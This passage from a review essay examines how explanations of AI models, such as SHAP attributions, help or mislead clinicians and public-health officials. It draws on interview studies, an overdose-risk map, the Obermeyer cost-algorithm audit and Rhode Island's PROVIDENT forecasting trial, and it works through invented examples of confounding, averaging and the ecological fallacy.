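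Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and become less important as clinicians learn how well it performs. That is plausible, but the researchers interviewed each participant only once, and none of the participants had used AI-driven decision support at work, so they were predicting how they would behave.

### What clinicians and patients ask for

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients whose data was used to build the model. To judge this, they asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had left out.

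Participants found the AUC hard to use. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still strike the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for a particular decision. Several wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. Clinicians disagreed about whether software should block predictions for patients outside a model's intended use, partly because some thought a doctor's judgment could be better than a fixed age limit for deciding whether to include, say, a fit 72-year-old.

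Mingels and colleagues describe a mistake that such information could have prevented. A Dutch tool called INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after a patient completes treatment meant to cure it. Another team used it to help choose the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. An attribution could have correctly explained every score without revealing that the team was using the tool for the wrong purpose.

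The interviewers showed participants three formats for documenting a model but no feature attributions, so the answers don't show that clinicians would choose documentation over explanations. The clinicians may also have been unusually interested in AI, since only 8 of the 26 invited took part.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalysed the same 16 interviews. Clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output, while the AI experts focused more on technical details and performance measures. Clinicians largely left it to institutions to establish trust and accountability, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. Because the reanalysis uses the same interviews, it does not independently confirm the first analysis.

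Legal responsibility may give doctors a separate reason to want explanations. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed 10 physicians about the errors they expected from medical AI. Mansi and Riedl note that physicians feel and are legally responsible for what happens to their patients. A doctor might want an explanation on file to justify her decision later, even if it didn't help her make it.

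Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers on AI interfaces for health professionals and found that designers had justified some of their choices mainly from their own perspective rather than clinicians'. They also stress the importance of evidence from the medical literature and details of the training data, which an attribution leaves out.

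Patients may want different explanations from physicians. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article on Bioengineer.org, describes a comparison of physicians with people who stood in for patients in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. Their satisfaction doesn't show that either group understood the explanations. The shared preference for causes also creates a risk for developers to consider, because readers who want a causal explanation may mistake an attribution for one.

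### Eleven officials and a map of overdose risk

Health officials have to explain their decisions to other organisations. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed a prototype map of overdose risk to 11 officials from three county health departments in Pennsylvania. The officials included medical staff, public health experts and administrators. They could try the map before discussing it in 30- to 45-minute online focus groups.

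The model behind the map estimates a person's risk of dying from an opioid overdose within six months. It uses 20 variables, such as the number of opioid prescriptions and the share paid for in cash, drawn largely from the state's register of controlled-drug prescriptions. The developers used the records of 3.0 million patients for training and testing and kept those of another 2.2 million for validation. The paper combines the two groups when it describes the model as trained on over 5 million patients.

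Sivaraman and colleagues calculated weekly scores for 2.8 million patients and averaged them by postcode area and county. An official who clicked on an area saw the average SHAP values for the variables that contributed most to its score. Another panel listed the five variables that had changed most since the previous week.

#### What the officials valued

The officials liked the map more than the score. One county had no maps of its own, and all three had relied on state reports and simple dashboards that could be days to months out of date. They thought a map could help them persuade local leaders to provide money and show hospitals and other partners why they should share data. They wanted to compare an area with the rest of its county, since officials in a county with high overall risk learn little from hearing that most of its areas are above the state average.

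The officials were less sure how to act on the score. One from the smallest department said it highlighted areas the department already knew about. Others wanted a threshold that would trigger a particular action, or a comparison with the same area's past scores. They also struggled to imagine explaining the score to people without technical training.

The model used age and sex but not race or ethnicity. The officials had mixed views on whether demographic variables should affect the score, but agreed that the map should show them, because the information could help officials argue for programmes for particular groups.

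#### A changing epidemic

Officials in all three departments doubted that prescription records still reflected the overdose problem. When the developers built the model, prescription opioids were a main cause of overdose deaths in Pennsylvania. Since then, illegally made fentanyl and mixtures of opioids and stimulants have caused a growing share of these deaths. One official said that "people aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago".

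The register also leaves out people who get no prescriptions. An official pointed out that some of them are at greater risk because they have no contact with a doctor. Officials wanted to add police and ambulance data and records of nonfatal overdoses. Sivaraman and colleagues note that risk factors from prescription records still correlate well with overdose deaths, including those from other drugs. A model can therefore rank people on the register well and still direct help away from people who aren't on it. SHAP values can't reveal this, because they only break down the scores of people in the data.

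#### Why the score didn't fall

Officials found the explanations most confusing when they tried to use them to track changes over time. One asked why an area's score wasn't falling even though its most important variable was moving in the right direction. If the department did what the model seemed to indicate and the score stayed the same, the official asked, "what do we need to do to make it change?"

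Sivaraman and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch: other variables change at the same time, and the map averages over many patients. As an invented example of how an average can mislead, suppose an area has 100 patients with a score of 30 deaths per 10,000 people and 900 with a score of 5, for an average of 7.5. If 200 of the low-risk patients stop getting prescriptions and drop out of the data, the average rises to 8.1, although nobody's risk has changed. If instead 50 of the high-risk patients lose their prescriptions and turn to fentanyl, the average falls to 6.3, while deaths may well rise.

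Another official noticed that the opioid dose had a negative attribution in some areas, although higher doses should increase risk. The researchers suggest that doctors may already take extra care with well-known risk factors, which would reduce deaths among those patients. A simpler possibility is that doses in those areas were below average, which could make the attribution negative because a SHAP value depends on how far an input is from its average.

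Sivaraman and colleagues recommend designing explanations so that changes in them match changes in the score. That would make the map easier to talk about but wouldn't answer the official's question about causes. To find out what would reduce overdoses, the department needs evidence about interventions such as handing out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

#### Vouching for the model

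An official who uses the score to justify a decision has to vouch for it to police, hospitals and elected leaders. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore suggest that credible validation may build trust more easily than examining individual predictions. They add that departments may need agreed thresholds for action, and that explanations could supply further evidence.

In the existing validation, the model's AUROC was 0.861, so it ranked people well. But about 12 in 10,000 people died in the group used for training and testing, compared with about 4 in 10,000 in the validation group. An AUROC can't show whether the scores were three times too high for the validation group, because multiplying every score by three doesn't change the ranking. Officials would need to know whether the scores were accurate as death rates, because the map presented them as expected deaths per 10,000 people.

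The focus groups covered three counties in one state, and nobody used the prototype to decide where to send help. The discussions provide good evidence about how the map would fit into officials' work, but none about whether it would prevent deaths.

### Explanation or validation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a broader case for validation and argue that explanations of single predictions can give doctors false reassurance. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the network found there. The doctor then assumes that the network used the sign she would have looked for. Like Rudin, they warn that she usually can't tell when an explanation misrepresents the model.

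They point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs work. In their view, hospitals should likewise rely on thorough validation of AI models, including at other hospitals and in different groups of patients. They say developers can still use explanations to look for faults, but regulators shouldn't require them for every model used in care.

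Health professionals seem to share some of these priorities. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six and collected questionnaires from 41. They ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons to trust AI, but consistently asked for explanations too. The ranking shows what would persuade these participants to use a model, which isn't necessarily what would make it safe.

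Most validation studies also fall short of drug trials, because they test whether predictions are accurate rather than whether patients do better. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't. Hospitals and health departments would also have to repeat the validation, because a drug's chemistry stays the same from year to year, but a model can become less accurate when the epidemic or the record system changes.

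Critics of relying on validation reply that a doctor can't judge from an average result how reliable a model is for the patient in front of her. Suppose a model is right for 92% of 950 patients who aren't on dialysis but only half of 50 who are. Its overall accuracy is about 90%, which would badly mislead a doctor treating someone on dialysis. Developers could report results for dialysis patients separately, as Ghassemi and colleagues would want, but only if they think to do so and have data on enough of these patients. Even detailed validation results couldn't reveal an error in one patient's data, such as the heart-failure patient's mixed-up blood sample.

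Explanations may not reliably catch such an error even when validation misses it, and in most of the randomised experiments they gave little or no help when the advice was wrong. Attributions also have the problem of averages, because they describe a model fitted to the same population. Hospitals should therefore decide whether to use a model based on its validation, and doctors shouldn't trust a poorly validated score because its explanation looks sensible.

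The argument for explanations is more convincing when a patient wants to contest a decision. If a man is refused a home visit, proof that the model is accurate for 90% of patients doesn't give him anything specific to dispute. But if the hospital tells him that the model counted one earlier admission, he can point out that he had three, and staff can correct the record and run the model again.

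## Explanations in population-level decisions

Public health officials work with areas and groups, and their data are mostly surveillance reports, which are counts of positive tests, admissions and deaths sent in by laboratories, hospitals and coroners. These reports are often late and incomplete, and an official who doubts last week's case count can't repeat the count the way a doctor can repeat a kidney test the same day. Forecasts are also harder for the people affected to challenge. A district of 40,000 people whose schools were closed because of a forecast can't check it as easily as a patient who knows how often he has been in hospital can correct the record behind his own score.

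Population-level decisions also differ from decisions about individual patients. A health department may move outreach workers to another town or restrict where people can travel and meet. Moving the workers leaves fewer for the people they were serving, and restrictions bind many people who gain little from them. The official has to defend the choice in public to the people it leaves worse off.

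In an emergency, that official may be a politician, because voters hold elected leaders responsible for the response and only those leaders have some of the necessary legal powers (Campbell, 2026, *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*). American governors, for example, can declare an emergency, which lets them reallocate money and suspend laws. Many governors have little training in public health. At a press conference, a governor will probably shorten a model's explanation to "cases are rising because of testing" or "because of travel". The explanation doesn't support such a claim about the epidemic, because it only shows what drove the model's forecast.

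### Twice the tests, twice the cases

Suppose a district, North, ran 1,000 tests last week and 10% were positive, so it reported 100 cases. This week it ran 2,000 tests, 10% were positive again, and it reported 200. A simple model forecasts next week's cases by multiplying this week's number of tests by the share that were positive. The table compares North with two other districts that also started at 1,000 tests and 10% positive. The last two columns use the Shapley method to split the increase in each forecast between these two inputs, with last week as the reference.

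| District | Tests this week | Share positive | Forecast | Credit to testing | Credit to share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | +100 | 0 |
| South | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 0 | +100 |
| East | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | +150 | +150 |

The attribution for North is faithful, and it is useful because it shows the official that North's forecast rose for a different reason from South's. But the official can't learn anything about transmission from it, because two very different weeks could have produced the same numbers.

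Infections may have held steady while the department opened another testing site that found cases it would otherwise have missed. Or infections may have doubled while a cold virus was spreading, so that twice as many people with coughs sought tests. Because colds and infections rose together, the share of positive tests stayed at 10%. The explanation attributes 100 points to testing in both cases. An official who concludes that cases rose only because of testing would be right in the first case, but in the second would dangerously overlook a doubling of infections.

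To tell the two apart, the department needs data that don't depend on who comes forward for a test, such as hospital admissions, the amount of virus in sewage, or tests on a random sample of residents. A better attribution method wouldn't help, because the model forecasts reported cases and the official wants to know about infections.

A counterfactual explanation could do more harm. If restrictions start at a forecast of 150 cases, the software might report that North would have stayed below the threshold with just over 500 fewer tests. This would accurately describe the model, but a mayor who wanted to keep the shops open could use it to lower the forecast by cutting tests, without preventing any infections.

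### Neighbourhoods and the people in them

Many public health models score areas using facts about areas, such as the share of residents who live alone. An attribution from such a model doesn't describe the residents. Consider two invented neighbourhoods with 10,000 people each:

| | Overdose deaths among people living alone | Overdose deaths among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 8 of 4,000 (0.2%) | 24 of 6,000 (0.4%) | 32 |
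| Hilltop | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 19 |

A model fitted to many neighbourhoods like these would predict more deaths in places where more people live alone. Its attribution for Riverside would list the share living alone as a reason for the high score. That is a sound basis for sending Riverside more naloxone, but it would be wrong to infer that people who live alone are more likely to die. In both neighbourhoods, they die half as often as their neighbours, and a campaign aimed at them would miss three-quarters of Riverside's deaths.

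The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. It is easy to make with a chart of attributions because the chart looks the same whether each row of the data describes a person or a place. Officials who want to know whom to help within a neighbourhood need records of individuals.

### When the epidemic changes

When an epidemic changes, a model fitted to earlier data still produces forecasts and explanations that reflect the earlier conditions. For example, a model fitted last winter may have learned that 2 in every 100 reported cases need a hospital bed. For 5,000 cases, it forecasts 100 admissions, and the explanation attributes this forecast to the case count. If a new strain puts 4 in every 100 reported cases in hospital, there will be 200 admissions, but the forecast and its explanation will stay the same because neither the case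 count nor the model has changed. Recomputing the explanation every morning would make it look current without making it more accurate.

Campbell describes an invented case of this kind, in which a state forecasts demand for hospital beds two to four weeks ahead during the flu season. A more severe strain arrives, the model underestimates admissions, and epidemiologists notice within 48 hours and adjust the figures by hand. Real staff might take longer, because they can't compare a two-week forecast with actual admissions until the two weeks have passed. To notice sooner, they would need an earlier sign, such as a rise in the share of cases that hospitals admit.

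Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, want organisations to monitor explanations continuously, with an automatic alert if they start to differ between groups. This could catch a model whose inputs have shifted. But the explanation doesn't change with the new strain, so the alert might never be triggered. Comparing forecasts with what happened is more dependable.

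### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

The best-known audit of a population-level health model found a serious fault by comparing the model's scores with patients' health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The programme automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment. The model did not use race as an input.

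The researchers had the scores and medical records of about 43,500 white and 6,100 Black patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared how many illnesses Black and white patients with the same score had. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Closing that gap would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

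The model's target, each patient's future cost, caused the problem. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Campbell notes that the American health system spends less on Black patients than on white ones, and that Black patients are less likely to seek and obtain care. A Black patient was therefore likely to be sicker than a white patient with the same predicted cost.

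Popoola and Sheppard write that the audit used SHAP to trace the disparity to particular inputs, and they treat it as showing what attributions can do. This appears to be a mistake. The audit mainly compared the score with the patients' actual health, and a SHAP chart does not include that comparison.

It is also doubtful that SHAP would have revealed the fault. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month and the other can't get time off work. SHAP would correctly show that specialist visits raised the first woman's score, and most doctors would find this reasonable, since sicker people do see more specialists. The second woman's SHAP chart would look reasonable too, but neither chart would show that she was just as ill.

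Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. A hospital could have published a faithful explanation of every score from the cost model and still have left out the additional Black patients whom the chronic-conditions model placed in that group.

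### Overdose forecasts in Rhode Island

Obermeyer and colleagues examined who would get help, but not whether the help worked. The PROVIDENT project in Rhode Island set out to test whether forecasts could prevent deaths. Working with the state health department, researchers built a model that identifies neighbourhoods at high risk of fatal overdoses in the next six months. Each neighbourhood is a census block group, usually home to 600 to 3,000 people. According to *Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, a study of how organisations used the forecasts, the fifth of neighbourhoods that the model selects consistently accounts for at least 40% of the overdoses that follow.

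If the selected neighbourhoods had exactly 40% of the state's deaths, they would average about 2.7 times as many deaths as unselected ones. This is useful for deciding where to send an outreach van, but 60% of the deaths would still occur elsewhere. If extra help cut deaths in the selected neighbourhoods by a fifth, the state's total would fall by 8%.

The trial ran from November 2021 to August 2024. The researchers randomised the state's 39 municipalities, according to the copy of the trial's registry record in BiotechHunter's *Preventing Overdose Using Information and Data From the Environment*. In the intervention group, agencies and community organisations received the forecasts and were to direct resources to high-risk neighbourhoods. The other municipalities continued to receive surveillance information and prevention resources, but no forecasts.

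The most easily found accounts of the trial do not yet show whether the forecasts reduced deaths. Brandon Marshall, an epidemiologist at Brown University, was due to discuss the findings in a webinar in April 2026, but NDARC's notice for it, *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026), doesn't include them.

The trial's result will also need careful interpretation. Providence has about a sixth of the state's population, so whichever group it joined would be hard to match with the other. Outreach organisations often work in several towns, and if they moved staff from comparison towns to the neighbourhoods on the map, the difference between the groups would overstate the statewide benefit. Even a clear success wouldn't show that explanations help officials, because the trial compared towns with and without forecasts.

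People using the project's online map could easily mistake background information for the model's reasons. *Public Health Dashboards in Overdose Prevention* describes a map designed for tablets and field use, with the neighbourhoods at risk shaded. The dashboard also shows social conditions, such as the percentage of residents who live alone or struggle with their rent. These figures describe the neighbourhood, not how the model calculated its risk. An outreach worker who sees that many residents of a shaded neighbourhood struggle with their rent may well conclude that this is why it is shaded, or even that rent problems are causing overdose deaths there.

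The forecasts also went out of date. *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services* follows the neighbourhoods through six sets of predictions. The model flagged 7.9% of them every time, 18.7% in several periods, and 73.4% rarely or never. It flagged about a fifth of neighbourhoods each time, so about 40% of those on any one list were on all six, and the rest were on only some. Some of this turnover may reflect real changes in the drug supply, but some is probably chance, because few people die of an overdose in any one neighbourhood in six months. Explaining each new flag could make chance variation look meaningful.

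Other PROVIDENT studies concern how people use the map. *An overdose forecasting dashboard for local harm-reduction response* follows three community organisations through their logins, surveys and training. Skinner, Neill and colleagues, in *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*, examine whether the model's priorities affected which neighbourhoods people looked at. Such studies can reveal that nobody opens the map, in which case no forecast could help, but evidence that people open it isn't evidence that it prevents overdoses.

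### Sewage, forecasts and imaginary policies

Sewage data could help the official in North district, because infected people shed virus whether or not they get tested. *Coupling wastewater‐based epidemiology with data‐driven machine learning for managing public health risks* (Pagsuyoin, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reports that by January 2025 the American national surveillance system held data from more than 1,500 sampling sites, representing 151 million people. It describes one model in which COVID-19 cases peaked three weeks after the virus surged at a treatment plant, and others that used sewage data from Athens to forecast hospital and intensive-care admissions.

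A hospital can call in extra staff on such a warning alone, but an official who wants to prevent the increase needs to know its causes.

Pagsuyoin and colleagues discuss a model by Fazli and Shakeri in which containment policies were the strongest predictor of COVID-19 incidence, ahead of the amount of virus in sewage. This ranking doesn't show whether stricter rules went with more cases or fewer, let alone that restrictions work better than anything else, though a minister could easily read it that way. Governments tend to tighten the rules when cases are rising, so the strictness of the rules partly reflects how worried officials were.

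Pagsuyoin and colleagues also propose entering hypothetical policies into a trained model to compare their effects. To their knowledge, nobody has explored this in practice. The same confounding that made the infection drug look harmful could distort these comparisons. Suppose a region imposed strict rules only during surges, and so had 900 cases a week under strict rules and 300 under loose ones. If the strict rules cut cases by a third, each strict week would have had 1,350 cases without them. But a model trained only on the rules and the case counts would forecast 900 cases under strict rules and 300 under loose ones. A minister who entered "loose rules" into the model during a surge would see the forecast fall by two-thirds, even though actually loosening the rules would raise cases by half.

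Adding sewage data would reduce this problem, because the model could compare weeks with similar amounts of virus. It wouldn't remove the influence of other things officials reacted to, such as full hospitals in the next region, so the imaginary policies are best treated as questions for a causal study. Pagsuyoin and colleagues say that decision-makers have not fully integrated such models into their work, and that the more complex ones are often hard to interpret.

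### How much evidence there is of actual use

Campbell (2026), in *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making*, searched for studies published from 2014 to 2024 on AI in decisions by elected officials and public health leaders. From 13,239 records, the review included seven studies, all about COVID-19. None measured whether decisions made with AI led to better health, or compared those decisions with ones made without AI.

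Chile has the clearest example of a forecasting system in use. Its dashboard combined machine-learning models with movement data from mobile phones, the census, blood tests for past infection, and case reports from the health ministry. According to the review, decision-makers could use it to help prevent infections, manage hospital resources and plan vaccinations. In Canada, software screened research papers for the committee that advises on vaccines. In Malaysia, a model predicted case numbers to inform restrictions on movement, but the study gives few details of how the government used the predictions.

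In three of the seven studies, AI mainly supplied information, and there was little record of how it affected policy. The review's summaries mention dashboards, maps and alerts, but no attribution, rule or other explanation of a model's output that reached the person making the decision. So the published evidence doesn't show that such explanations improved an outbreak decision, or even that officials consulted them.

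Governments may well use more AI than the review found. It included only work in English and excluded conference papers, where early projects often appear, and health departments have little reason to write journal articles about their software. Still, almost no published cases support the claim that explanations already help politicians manage outbreaks.

### What makes a decision accountable?

In a viewpoint article, Campbell calls for governments to require explainable systems, so that the public can understand the logic behind an outcome, and for a clear way to challenge AI-informed decisions. There is a good case for this. If a laboratory clears a backlog and reports 600 old tests in one day, an attribution could show that a jump in testing pushed a town over the threshold for restrictions. The mayor would then have a specific error to dispute, as the patient with the miscounted admissions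 did.

An explanation could also set out a whole argument. *PHAX* (İlgen, Dubey and Hattab, 2025), from researchers at Germany's national public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, proposes software that presents a model's output as a claim, with supporting reasons and possible objections, and adapts the wording for patients, clinicians or policymakers. One of its patterns of argument is roughly that officials should impose a lockdown because the goal is to keep intensive-care units from overflowing and a lockdown promotes that goal. Writing out the argument makes it easy to find and challenge the claim that a lockdown promotes the goal. The format can't supply evidence for that claim, however, and so far the proposal rests on illustrative examples rather than on decisions that officials have made with it.

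The main objection is that the most important choices are made before there is any output to explain. Someone decides what the model should predict, which records it learns from, and how high a score must be before anyone acts. The PROVIDENT researchers and the state health department agreed to prioritise a fifth of the neighbourhoods, including at least one in every municipality. Under that rule, a neighbourhood in a lower-risk town can be prioritised ahead of a riskier one in Providence. Attributions for the two risk scores would only make this more confusing to residents of the Providence neighbourhood, whereas one sentence about the rule would explain the decision and give them a reason they could dispute.

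A German study shows how the choice of data can matter in the same way. The model in *Data-driven identification of outpatient-suitable procedures* (Messerle and Schreyögg, 2026) scores medical procedures by how suitable they are for treatment without a hospital admission. Messerle and Schreyögg hope it will inform the national list of outpatient procedures, which health insurers negotiate with representatives of hospitals and doctors. They trained it on 1,130 procedures already classed as outpatient and 640 classed as inpatient, using data from about 115 million hospital stays between 2014 and 2019. They used SHAP to explain the scores.

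During those years, German hospitals earned more by admitting patients. In 2019 they admitted about two-thirds of patients having procedures on the outpatient list. A long average stay may therefore reflect how hospitals were paid as well as how much care patients needed. SHAP can correctly show that long stays lowered a procedure's score, but the negotiators also need to know that the payment rules they are trying to change helped produce those stays. Similarly, a model trained on the old list learns what past negotiators agreed to, which may not be what is safe today.

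The public therefore has more reason to scrutinise the choice of target, data and threshold. Officials can disclose all three in plain language, even if nobody can interpret the model. Some American states have begun to require broadly similar disclosures. Campbell reports that a 2024 Maryland law requires state bodies to keep inventories of high-risk AI systems and assess them, and that New York requires agencies to publish details of their automated decision systems. A presidential order of December 2025 may weaken such laws, because it authorises federal challenges to state rules that conflict with a national framework.

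Disclosure has limits too. Campbell warns that ethical guidelines, transparency principles and oversight bodies don't necessarily change what happens in practice. Disclosing that the care-programme model predicted costs might not have revealed its harm, because readers could have thought cost a reasonable stand-in for illness. Obermeyer and colleagues could show the harm because they had individual scores and health records to compare. A health department that wants outsiders to hold it to account should give independent researchers secure access to the score of each area or person, the help that followed, and what happened afterwards.
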